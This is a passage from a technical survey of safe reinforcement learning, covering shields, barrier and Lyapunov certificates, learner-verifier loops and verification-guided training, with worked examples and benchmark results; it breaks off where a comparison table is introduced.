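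**The probability.** By the theorem mentioned in the last section, the shielded system is safe up to step t with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ limits the chance that the error bound fails at each step. To keep the risk over all H steps below p, the engineer therefore needs

(1 − δ)^H ≥ 1 − p, or δ ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^(1/H)

which is close to p/H when p is small. The condition printed in the paper divides by exp(H) instead of taking a root. It does not follow from the theorem, and it would accept almost any model.

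VELM does not establish that δ is small enough. Its ε is the largest error on the data used to fit the formula, which, as the last section explained, is weak evidence about the error in states nobody has visited. VELM also has no model at the start, so its first controller, a random network, explores the real system without a shield. Wang and Zhu's definition of safe exploration excludes this controller. Exploring without a shield is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical machine the first round could be the most dangerous.

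**The results.** Wang and Zhu ran VELM on ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each. It had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, and almost none after the first controller. SPICE also intervened far more often on most tasks:

| Task | Actions replaced by VELM | Actions replaced by SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 23% | 78% |
| Robot, obstacle beside the path | 11% | 70% |
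| Robot, obstacle in the path | 26% | 34% |
| Road with a speed limit | 3% | 18% |
| Car circling an obstacle | 17% | 44% |
| CartPole | 12% | 81% |
| CartPole, reward for moving far from the centre | 16% | 55% |
| CartPole, reward for tilting the pole | 1% | 78% |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% |

The comparison favours VELM because it has both fewer interventions and fewer violations. A low intervention rate alone could mean that the shield misses dangers. Wang and Zhu attribute SPICE's unnecessary interventions and missed dangers to its linear approximation, which is least accurate on strongly nonlinear systems such as CartPole.

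VELM earned about as much reward as unshielded Soft Actor-Critic on every task except the molecular network, where its shield replaced nearly half the actions. That system has seven state variables and starts close to the unsafe region. Building shields took about 28% of the running time and fitting formulas about 9%, a much smaller overhead than REVEL's. Wang and Zhu left CRABS, a method based on learned certificates, out of the comparison because it completed only about ten episodes a day.

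These tasks suit symbolic regression, since short equations describe most of them. A walking robot is harder to model because its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and no short formula made of sines and products captures that well.

### Returning to a known safe region

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process for the dynamics, as PILCO did, so it needs no list of mathematical operators. But it assumes that the engineer already has a linear fallback controller and an invariant set for that controller, neither of which VELM needs.

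The shield lets the network take the system out of the invariant set as long as the fallback controller could bring it back. Before each action, the shield predicts the next state and then up to N further steps under the fallback controller. Each prediction is a Gaussian distribution, and the shield draws an ellipsoid meant to contain almost all of its probability. It allows the action if every ellipsoid avoids the unsafe states and the last one lies entirely inside the invariant set. Otherwise the fallback controller acts. The previous check has already shown that this controller can return the system to the invariant set, and the same reasoning applies at each step.

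The risks at each step add up, so with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 200 steps is safe with probability at least 0.98, and one of 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.9. Checking that tolerance by simulation would take about 46,000 failure-free runs before every action, which is why Goodall and Belardinelli compute the ellipsoids directly. Even so, in a timing test on CartPole, which needs an action every 0.02 seconds, choosing an action took 0.7 seconds with N = 5 and 6.5 seconds with N = 100.

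These bounds depend on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, so that its stated uncertainty matches its real errors. The predictions must also be close to normally distributed, but in the paper's tests on a task with an obstacle, they failed a statistical check of this at 13 of 21 steps. The paper also sizes the ellipsoids using the formula for a single variable. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains about 99.2% of a normal distribution, not 99.99%, so the stated bounds are probably too optimistic.

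The measured results are better than these objections suggest. At the end of training, the shielded learner had no violations in five runs on each of ten tasks, while CPO had violations on eight of the tasks. The shielded learner did have violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated.

Shielding reduced reward by varying amounts. On a version of CartPole that rewards the cart for moving at a set speed, the shielded learner scored 31. A shield that used the exact dynamics scored 65, and CPO scored 152 with 98% of its runs safe. Much of the reward was evidently in states from which the shield could not prove that the cart could return to safety.

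The most extreme case is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy contributed nothing. The robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright but never hopped. The invariant set around a standing posture was so small that the shield could not prove the robot would return to it after anything like a hop. Goodall and Belardinelli describe finding larger sets for such systems as an open problem.

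### Shields that permit some risk

In most systems with random events, no action is completely safe, so a shield has to allow some probability of failure. Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can always keep the risk below a given limit without interfering with some sufficiently safe policies. Shields against certain failure do not have this problem.

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, and the permitted risk is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal exit in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, so it is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. A shield observes only the room that the robot has entered. If it allows the fatal exit in both rooms, it permits the policy that is certain to fail, and if it blocks that exit in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy.

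Heck and colleagues propose shields that start strict and become more permissive as they process records of past decisions, without exceeding the risk limit. A popular shortcut is to block an action if it is much riskier than the safest alternative. They show that this gives no guarantee about the total risk, because several small risks can each pass the test and still add up to more than the limit.

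*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the permitted risk among the steps. It trains a backup policy only to avoid violations, alongside the task policy that pursues reward. The shield allows an action if, with the backup policy in control afterwards, the probability of ever violating the requirement is below that step's share. If the total permitted risk is 0.05 over 100 steps, an equal share is 0.0005. Goodall and Belardinelli consider equal shares too strict, and in practice they deduct from the total only the risk that each step actually takes.

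The requirement can depend on past events. In the video game Seaquest, for example, a submarine that has picked up a diver must surface within 30 steps. RECREG tracks such requirements with a *finite automaton*, a small machine that reads events one at a time and whose state records how far the sequence has progressed. The automaton for the diver requirement has 31 states.

For systems with finitely many states, RECREG has three modes:

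- **Exact.** The engineer supplies the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step.
- **Model-based.** The learner estimates the probabilities by counting transitions. The guarantee holds once it has tried every action in every state often enough.
- **Model-free.** The learner estimates the probability of a violation directly. The guarantee holds only once the estimates have converged.

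"Often enough" is a severe condition. The number of visits for each state and action grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² × |S| × log(|A||S|/δ)

where H is the number of steps within which danger shows itself, ε′ the permitted error, |S| the number of states, |A| the number of actions and δ the chance that the estimates are wrong. For a grid of 225 cells with five actions, H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about two billion visits for every action in every cell, before any constant factor. The interval shield in the last section used at most 20,000. No learner will meet this condition in practice, so during training the model-based mode relies on estimates that usually work.

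In the exact mode, Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, which also knows the dynamics but distributes risk over the possible next states. RECREG earned more reward on all four tasks. On a small version of Pacman, it scored 0.995 against ProbShield's 0.966, and 99.7% of its runs were safe. On one task, only 95.1% of its runs were safe, which missed the required 96% by about one standard error. ProbShield's more complex choices give it better guarantees of optimal reward in theory but make learning harder.

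For images and other high-dimensional observations, RECREG uses DreamerV3 and adds an output to the learned model that predicts violations. It simulates many continuations of a proposed action under the backup policy and estimates the risk as the share that end in a violation. On Seaquest, with five seeds, it earned more reward than the other DreamerV3 variants while keeping violations rare. Ordinary DreamerV3 also rarely violated one of the two requirements, because playing well already meant obeying that requirement.

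This version proves nothing about the real system. Its check averages over futures imagined by the model, and the theory applies to the real system only if the model is correctly calibrated. DreamerV3's training does not ensure calibration, for the reasons given in the section on learners.

### What blocked actions do to learning

When the shield replaces a rejected action with a fallback, an off-policy learner can train on the resulting transition, provided it records the fallback as the action taken. If it records the result under the rejected action instead, the critic will treat that action as harmless, and the policy may keep proposing it. The machine is then safe only while the shield is in place. In the experiments with Gaussian processes, the network was still unsafe without its shield at the end of training.

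RECREG instead assigns a rejected action a value of zero. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that with this rule, learning converges to the best policy the shield permits, provided rewards are never negative. If the permitted actions all had negative values, a value of zero would make a rejected action look like the best choice.

Interventions can also slow learning directly. Anderson and colleagues note that when the shield acts, the result does not depend on the network, so REVEL's learner gets no useful information about how to improve the network. Their bound on lost reward grows with the frequency of interventions, and Wang and Zhu's bound has a similar term. SPICE's results fit this pattern, since its shield intervened often and it earned much lower rewards than the unshielded learner.

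VELM and the Gaussian process method partly avoid the problem because their networks train on the learned model, where no shield blocks them. The shield affects only which real transitions they collect. Training on a model also makes their sample efficiency hard to interpret. On CartPole, the Gaussian process learner reached the best possible score with less than a tenth of the experience that CPO and a similar method needed, but those methods learned without a model and had no fallback controller to start from. The saving probably comes from the model, as it did for PILCO, and not from the shield.

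The 2018 cruise-control experiment is the clearest comparison because it ran the same learner with and without a shield. The results favour shielding, but the experiment used a small table of values and a model that was already correct. A shield reduces the number of samples a learner needs when it rules out actions that the learner would otherwise have to reject by trial and error. An inaccurate model makes the shield more likely to rule out actions that lead to reward, and the learner then needs more samples.

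Some models, such as Gaussian processes, stay uncertain about states far from their data. If the shield keeps the learner away from those states because of this uncertainty, it collects no data there to reduce the uncertainty. The learner then has to explore outwards from the edge of the known region, one short step at a time. A model with a known form does not have this limitation, since a few transitions near x = 0.5 can determine the factor 1.1 for the whole range.

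## Certificates that prove safety for all time

Reachability analysis follows a system one step at a time, and the sets of states it computes often grow until the proof fails. A *certificate* avoids this stepping by using a function that assigns a number to every state. The function is chosen so that checking a single-step condition at every state in a region proves a property that holds for all future time. The invariant sets behind many shields are the simplest example.

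### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* h separates the states the system may visit from those it must never reach. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set three conditions for a given policy:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state.
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(next x) ≥ 0 for every next state the model allows.

Safety follows by induction. Condition 1 ensures that h is not negative at the start, and condition 3 ensures that if h is not negative at one step, it is not negative at the next. So h never becomes negative, and by condition 2 the system never enters an unsafe state. Checking condition 3 once over the whole region covers every step, however long the system runs.

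In the one-number system, let the controller be u = −kx. Then next x = (1.1 − k)x + w, with w at most ε in magnitude, and h(x) = 1 − |x| is a candidate barrier. The worst case starts at x = 1 or x = −1 with the disturbance pushing outwards, and it ends at a distance of |1.1 − k| + ε from zero. The set from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant exactly when

|1.1 − k| + ε ≤ 1

| Error bound ε | Values of k that keep x in range |
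|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 to 2.0 |
| 0.39 | 0.49 to 1.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| 0.81 | 0.91 to 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.1 only |
| Above 1 | None |

The bounds 0.39 and 0.81 come from the section on data, where eleven samples were either evenly spaced or bunched near zero. With the bunched samples, u = −0.5x cannot be proved safe, although it is safe on the true system. The stronger controller u = −1.1x can still be proved safe. Once ε exceeds 1, no controller of any form can be proved safe, because the possible next states span more than the permitted range.

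Differential equations have no "next state", so the condition applies to the rate at which h changes. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that at every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted action satisfies

rate of change of h + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As h approaches 0, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing. A function that meets this condition is a *control barrier function*. It establishes that a safe action always exists without fixing a policy, so a shield can use it to screen a learner's actions.

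### Lyapunov functions

To prove that the system also settles at a target, engineers use a *Lyapunov function* V. V is 0 at the target and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

V(next x) < V(x)

This must hold at every state except the target in a *level set*, the set of all states where V(x) is at most some number c. Then, if the dynamics are continuous, every trajectory that starts in the level set stays there and converges to the target. The states from which the system converges to the target are its *region of attraction*. For a pendulum with friction, energy is a natural choice of V.

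With V(x) = |x| and no disturbance, the condition holds in the one-number system for any k between 0.1 and 2.1. With a disturbance, x cannot settle exactly at zero. Under u = −0.5x, the next |x| is at most 0.6|x| + ε, so |x| is certain to shrink only when it is above 2.5ε. With ε = 0.05, x approaches the band between −0.125 and 0.125 and may then keep moving within it.

The condition has to hold on a whole level set because the system can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it. For example, a robot arm that is at the edge of the permitted angles and still moving outwards will leave the box and enter a region where the condition hasn't been checked. The guarantee therefore covers only the largest level set that fits inside the checked region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) gives an example with a controller that levitates an iron ball. V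 decreased over a region larger than any level set inside it, so the proven region was smaller than the one where the controller probably works.

Many tasks combine a goal with something to avoid. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use one function for both, with two thresholds α > β and a fixed decrease η:

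- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state.
- V(next x) ≤ V(x) − η at every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

V starts at or below β and only decreases, so it never reaches α. If V is also bounded below, it cannot keep decreasing by η forever, so the system must reach the goal.

### Random disturbances

If w follows a normal distribution, it has no largest value. Any interval can then be left in one step, and over unlimited time the one-number system is certain to leave the range eventually. A proof can still bound the probability that the system reaches a goal before anything goes wrong. The certificate for this is a *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a function V whose average next value is lower than its present value. To prove a probability of at least p, it must satisfy:

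- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- average of V(next x) ≤ V(x) − η at every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), for some fixed η > 0.

Suppose V is at least 100 in every unsafe state. The average of V starts at 1 or less and does not rise. Since V is never negative, a chance of more than 1% of reaching an unsafe state would push the average above 1, so the chance is at most 1%. The steady decrease η also means the system cannot run forever without reaching either the goal or an unsafe state.

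For example, let u = −0.5x and let w have a standard deviation of 0.05. The system starts with |x| at most 0.5, the goal is to bring |x| down to 0.15, and |x| ≥ 1 is unsafe. The function V(x) = (2x)² equals 1 at the edge of the starting set and 4 at the edge of the unsafe set, so it proves a probability of at least 0.75. V(x) = (2x)⁸ also meets the conditions and reaches 256 at the unsafe edge, which raises the proven probability to 0.996 for the same system. A weak guarantee may therefore reflect a poor certificate rather than a dangerous controller.

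### The loop between learner and verifier

No general method finds a Lyapunov function by hand. Older software searches for polynomials, but some simple systems have no polynomial solution. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, test their tool on one with two short equations, for which other researchers had proved that no polynomial Lyapunov function works over the whole state space. Many researchers therefore train a neural network to be the certificate, in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

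1. The learner samples states and trains V, and often the policy too, to reduce the violations of the conditions at those states.
2. The verifier searches the entire region for a violation.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data, often with some of its neighbours, and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

For example, suppose the weak motor from the first section, which can push by at most 0.08, has no disturbance, and the controller always pushes towards zero as hard as needed. The learner first proposes h(x) = 1 − |x|, and the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, which moves to 1.02. The learner then shrinks the set by proposing 0.9 − |x|, and the verifier returns x = 0.9, which moves to 0.91. The candidate 0.8 − |x| passes because x = 0.8 moves to 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.8.

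Only the verifier has to be sound. A bad candidate certificate wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, so candidates can come from any source. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model generates candidate certificates, and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them.

The loop may never finish, since each round of training can create new violations. Designers reduce this risk by building some of the conditions into the formula for V. The networks in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) are positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier has less to check. Whether training succeeds also depends on how it starts. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for CartPole with counterexamples from the outset, and no run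 produced a verifiable result. When they first trained on states from both inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, every run succeeded.

Marzari and colleagues observe that learned certificates must themselves be verified. The verifier no longer has to chain 500 copies of the controller, but it must check an additional network over a whole region. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems described by differential equations, the verifier must also bound the gradient of V, which general-purpose solvers do poorly for larger networks. Vertovec and colleagues instead extended linear bounds to gradients and split the state space wherever the bounds were too loose, which let them verify larger barrier networks.

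Hyperlyve, the tool from Yarbrough and colleagues, lists all the regions in which the ReLU network is linear and checks them in parallel. Within each region, V takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to show that V is positive. The gradient of V is also constant within each region, so the tool only has to bound the system's equations.

Most tools do not check a small region around the target, where V is nearly 0 and its decrease is hard to confirm. For Hyperlyve, this region extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. Excluding a larger region can hide a real fault. *LLM2Cert* revisits a two-state system for which an earlier study had verified a certificate everywhere except within 0.1 of the target. The controller in that study did not hold the system still at the target, so the system could not have settled there. Li and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier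 methods.

### Certificates for a learned model

Unlike a proof for 50 steps, a proof of safety for unlimited time needs an error bound that holds at every state in the certified set simultaneously, with a single stated probability. If the bound could fail separately at each step, confidence in it would shrink as the horizon grew and fall to zero over unlimited time.

Berkenkamp and colleagues designed their 2017 method around such a bound. Gaussian process data enlarge a provably safe region in a repeating cycle:

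1. Update the policy to reduce its predicted cost, with a penalty for states where V might not fall.
2. Find the largest level set in which V falls under every model within the confidence bounds.
3. Inside that set, find the state and action about which the model is most uncertain, among those whose next state is certain to stay in the set.
4. Drive the system there using the current policy, take the measurement and update the model.

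A computer cannot test every state, so they test a grid and require an extra margin. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, the worst-case V(next x) at each grid point must be below V(x) − Lτ, where L limits how fast the change in V can vary between states. In the one-number system with u = −0.5x and V = |x|, their formula gives L = 2.65. A grid with τ = 0.01 then proves a decrease only where |x| is above 2.5ε + 0.066, which is 0.19 for ε = 0.05 and 0.09 for ε = 0.01. Better data therefore extend the proof closer to the target as well as further from it, but with a finite grid the proof always fails near the target.

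The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, and sensors measure its full state with limited noise.
- The engineer knows Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the policy.
- The Gaussian process bound is correct for all states and actions jointly.
- Someone supplies a Lyapunov function.
- An initial policy already stabilises the system in a small region around the target, which covers the states where the grid fails.

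Under these assumptions, the system never leaves its true region of attraction while it learns, with a single stated probability that covers the entire run. The theorem also guarantees that an idealised version of the method eventually explores as far as a learner that knew the dynamics to within a small error. The practical version lacks this second guarantee.

The pendulum experiment described earlier used a policy network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the enlarged safe region still lay inside the true one. But with β fixed at 2, the experiment did not establish the joint bound in the third assumption, so it does not prove safety for all time.

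They set V to the predicted future cost under the policy, which a reinforcement learner already estimates. Without discounting, V equals the current step's cost plus the future cost from the next state, so it falls at every step with a positive cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, V falls only where the current cost is more than 1% of V. The critic, which is the learner's estimate of V, is therefore a promising candidate for a certificate, but it still has to be checked.

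Luo and Ma's method, CRABS, drops the grid and trains a neural barrier function together with the policy and the model. It aims for no violations at all during training, starting from a policy that is safe but earns little reward. The barrier has the form

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state and softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. B is a handwritten function that is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, h is about 1 − ln 2 = 0.31, and at any unsafe state it is negative, so the first two barrier conditions hold whatever f is. Training only has to achieve condition 3. To find violations, CRABS moves a population of candidate states around at random, favouring places where the predicted next state has a low h. While exploring, it shields noisy versions of the policy's action, with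 the certified policy as the fallback.

CRABS was tested on four pendulum and CartPole tasks with two to four state variables. In one of them, the reward is highest when the pendulum leans at about 24 degrees, the largest angle at which the motor can still hold it, so a slight overshoot makes a fall unavoidable. CRABS had no violations in four runs on each task. The other methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the easiest pendulum task. Ordinary Soft Actor-Critic earned more reward than CRABS on both CartPole tasks. A version of CRABS with a handwritten barrier violated the safety requirement many times, so learning the barrier was important.

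This is strong experimental evidence but not a proof, and Luo and Ma say they do not offer end-to-end formal guarantees. A random search for violations is falsification, so it can miss one. The set of possible next states also contains only the predictions of several networks. The true next state will almost never match one of them exactly, so condition 3 holds for the predictions but not necessarily for the system.

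### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues verified their certificates with Marabou. In their task, a 12-kilogram spacecraft with two thrusters must dock with another without exceeding a speed limit that drops as it approaches. Their controller had two layers of 20 neurons, and their certificate had two layers of 30. They retrained both whenever Marabou found a counterexample. The controller was much smaller than the one in the docking benchmark that closed-loop tools left unresolved.

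Standard training did not reliably produce safe controllers. In 4,000 simulated trials per network size, a controller with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but obeyed the speed limit only 5% of the time. One with two layers of 64 neurons did both every time.

Two techniques made the proofs feasible. The first, *filtering*, sets V by rule to −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network has to learn V only for the remaining states. Without filtering, one run in 25 produced a valid certificate within 12 hours, and only for starting positions within 1 metre of the target along each axis. With filtering, all five runs succeeded for starting positions within 2 metres, two of five succeeded within 3 metres, and none succeeded within 4.

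*Composition* divides the journey into stages, so each proof covers a shorter journey. The first controller docks from within 3 metres. The second starts from within 5 metres and must reach either the dock or any state that the first certificate covers. Further stages extend the range to 7, 9 and 11 metres, and a simple rule selects the controller for the current position. The five stages took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five attempts at each stage.

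The certificate guarantees that the spacecraft eventually docks, but not necessarily soon, because the certificate requires V to fall by only 10⁻⁷ per step. Even if V never fell below −10, a descent from 1 could take 110 million steps. Most of the simulated controllers that docked reliably took between 50 and 60 steps.

Such a small margin also leaves almost no room for model error. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance, an error of ε in the predicted state can raise V(next x) by up to Lε, so a decrease is guaranteed only for errors below 10⁻⁷/L. The actual decrease may be larger at most states, but the verifier did not check that. The proof uses a linear approximation of orbital motion, and the approximation's error on a real spacecraft could easily exceed this limit.

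### The largest verified systems

The strongest results from 2025 and 2026 differ in what they prove as well as in size:

| System | State variables | What the proof establishes | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a strong motor (Li and colleagues) | 2 | Reaches a small set around the target | About 6 times the previous best volume | 4 seconds |
| CartPole (Li and colleagues) | 4 | Reaches a small set around the target | 330 times the previous best volume | 21 hours |
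| Two-joint arm (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 4 | V falls throughout a box | Angles within 22.5 degrees, turning speeds within 0.39 radians per second | 53 minutes |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane (Li and colleagues) | 6 | Never leaves a set | One level set of V | 58 hours |
| Epidemic in a network, no controller (Yarbrough and colleagues) | 10 | V falls throughout the region | Infection levels, which lie between 0 and 1 | 77 seconds |

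The times from Yarbrough and colleagues include training the certificate and are averages over successful runs, while those from Li and colleagues cover verification only. Structure matters more than the number of variables. An epidemic model with ten variables took just over a minute, but an arm with four variables and a neural controller took almost an hour. On that arm, two competing tools timed out after an hour and a third failed with an error.

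For the six-state quadrotor, Li and colleagues could not verify that V falls throughout the region of attraction. They verified this only in a thin shell, where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. The state changes continuously, so it would have to cross the shell to escape. This proves that the quadrotor never leaves the set inside the shell, but not that it settles at the target, so V serves only as a barrier function. A system that moves in discrete steps could jump across such a thin shell.

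The evidence for their much larger regions for six-state systems is a search that found no counterexamples. For a 12-state quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, although more than a million simulated flights all reached the target. *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) puts the limit of exactly verified neural Lyapunov methods at six to twelve states. The figure of twelve needs some caution, since Li and colleagues report that no previous method gave any region for their 12-state quadrotor.

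Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, verified a ten-state quadrotor with a related certificate, called a *contraction metric*. It measures the distance d between two trajectories in a way that depends on the state, and the proof shows that

d after t seconds ≤ e^(−0.1t) × d at the start

so the distance halves about every seven seconds. A quadrotor that starts off its planned path therefore returns to it. The verified region covers positions within 10 metres, speeds within 5 metres per second and tilts within 22.5 degrees. Training and verification together took under 11 minutes on a desktop computer. The speed comes partly from a theorem that reduces the matrices to check from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024 for each part of the region.

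This is the most impressive combination of size and speed among these results, but it does not prove safety for all time throughout that region. The inequality holds only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them, stay inside the region. In simulation, some flights left it and then returned. The proof also does not account for the motors' limits.

Safety can be guaranteed for starts close enough to the planned path. By the paper's simplest bound, the initial error must be less than the path's margin inside the region divided by √50 (about 7). For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the tilt limit of 0.39 radians sets the margin, so the guarantee covers starts within about 5 centimetres or 3 degrees. Exact distances might extend the guarantee to more starts, but they are difficult to compute.

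All these proofs assume the given equations are correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the stability benchmark in the 2026 verification competition replaces a quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so a proof applies to a real quadrotor only if someone also bounds the network's error. Where a full check in advance would take too much computation, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) proposes checking the certificate while the machine runs. The certificates in this section that are built on learned dynamics, for the pendulum, CartPole and the iron ball, cover at most four state variables.

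## Training a controller so that its proof succeeds

The certificate loops in the last section retrain a network whenever the verifier finds a counterexample. Proofs over a fixed number of steps can guide training in a similar way, without a certificate. More commonly, an engineer trains a controller for reward alone, freezes it and then runs the verifier. If the proof fails, the engineer trains another controller and runs the verifier again.

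In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022) explain why verifying a controller only after training wastes effort. Verification may be inconclusive because the verifier's sets are larger than the true ones, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them small. If the fault is real, the engineer discovers it only after the whole training run. More training may not help, since changing a network's weights has unpredictable effects on the properties it satisfies.

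### High reward does not predict a successful proof

A proof can fail even for a controller with a high score, which makes retraining more wasteful. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) showed this in *VESPA* on CartPole, where the reward fully covers the safety requirement because the controller earns one point per step until the pole falls too far or the cart leaves the track. They picked six decision-tree controllers that averaged at least 490 of the 500 possible points and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps, or four seconds. None of the proofs succeeded, and one covered only 27 steps.

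The failures are hard to find by testing. One of the six controllers failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 25 million episodes.

The number of verified steps depends on the looseness of the verifier's bounds as well as on the controller, so a low number does not mean that the pole soon falls. König and colleagues found actual failures within 200 steps for only two of the six controllers. They also divided the part of the starting region that led to the first reported violation into 16 pieces. In 16 of 21 cases, every piece then passed the step at which the original proof had failed.

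Three of the six controllers came from a batch of 21 that the researchers extracted from neural networks. None of the 21 passed at 200 steps, and 20 had real failures. Training more controllers of the same kind would probably not have produced one that passed.

### An early loop: Trainify

Trainify, by Jin and colleagues, makes verification part of training by simplifying what the network observes. It divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the box instead of the exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, and the controlled system becomes a finite graph of boxes and transitions. A model checker, which exhaustively checks such graphs, can then test requirements written in temporal logic, including that the system eventually reaches a goal.

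If a requirement fails, Trainify splits the boxes in the counterexample into smaller ones and trains again, so the controller can make finer distinctions in those regions. On six classic control tasks, the resulting controllers were easier to verify than conventionally trained ones and earned competitive rewards.

Trainify assumes known dynamics and, like other grid methods, needs exponentially more boxes as the number of state variables grows. Refining only the boxes that cause verification to fail delays this growth but does not prevent it.

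### Turning the verifier's bound into a loss

Training can also use the verifier's bounds directly. Linear and interval bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the network's weights, so a computer can calculate how each bound changes with each weight. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights until the bounds satisfy the requirement.

In the one-number system without a disturbance, let the controller be the small ReLU network from the section on verification, with an adjustable gain k in place of 0.5. It then computes u = −kx. For starting states between −1 and 1, interval propagation with four equal pieces gives, for k up to 1.1,

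|next x| ≤ 1.1 − 0.5k

At k = 0.1 the bound is 1.05, so the proof fails by 0.05. Raising k by 0.1 lowers the bound by 0.05, so at k = 0.2 the proof just succeeds.

A loose bound can push training in the wrong direction. Without splitting, interval propagation gives a bound of 1.1 + k, and gradient descent on that bound would reduce k to 0. The controller would then no longer act, and the bound would be 1.1, still too high for a proof. The verifier's bounds therefore have to be fairly tight to be useful as a training signal.

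Wu and colleagues apply this idea to neural controllers over many steps. For an obstacle that occupies positions a to b, and a predicted range of positions from l to h, their penalty is

max(h − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0)

This is positive if the predicted range overlaps the obstacle and zero if the range lies entirely to one side. With an obstacle from 0.6 to 0.7 and a predicted range of 0.5 to 0.65, the penalty is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The total training loss is

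ordinary safe-learning loss + λ × penalty on the bounds

The first term comes from a standard algorithm for learning with safety costs and keeps the controller useful. The weight λ rises as the penalty shrinks, up to a limit, so that small remaining violations still affect training.

### How Wu and colleagues lengthen the proof

Applying this loss to a 50-step horizon from the start would work badly, because bounds that far ahead are too loose to give a useful gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore build up to it:

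1. Train an ordinary controller with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, and divide the starting region into cells.
2. Bound the states reachable from each cell after one step. Train with the combined loss on the cells whose bounds touch an unsafe state, until none remain or the round limit runs out.
3. Store every cell whose bound came close to an unsafe state, together with the step at which it did.
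4. Repeat for two steps, three steps and so on up to the target, including the stored cells in each round of training.

A weight change that makes step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe, and the final proof has to cover both. Training on the stored cells prevents this kind of forgetting, because the cells that only just passed at step 12 are the most likely to fail again.

Backpropagation through 50 copies of the controller and the dynamics model would exceed the memory of a typical graphics processor. So the method divides the horizon into intervals, computes a box that contains the states at the end of each interval, and starts the next calculation from that box. Only the calculations for the last interval must be stored in full for backpropagation. Restarting from a box can loosen the bounds, but training partly compensates because it adjusts the controller to make these boxes smaller.

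The researchers timed 20 rounds of training on a single cell. At five steps, reuse made almost no difference. At longer horizons it saved most of the time:

| Task | Horizon | With reuse | Without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 20 steps | 25 seconds | 186 seconds |
| Car avoiding obstacles | 20 steps | 26 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 20 steps | 20 seconds | 152 seconds |
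| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 8 steps | 50 seconds | 404 seconds |

After the curriculum, some cells may still fail verification. The method groups these cells by type of violation, such as which obstacle the bound touches, and fine-tunes a copy of the controller for each group. It repeats this until every cell has a controller with a proof, though it is not guaranteed to finish. At run time, the system looks up its starting state and uses the matching controller for the whole run. A single controller covered 97% to 99% of the cells in the car-avoidance task and the two vertical-plane quadrotor tasks, but only 75% for the three-dimensional quadrotor.

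### What the longer proofs cover

Wu and colleagues compared their method with five safe-learning algorithms, including two versions of PPO that penalise violations. None of the five trains against a verifier's bounds. The table gives the longest horizon for which the proof covers the whole starting region:

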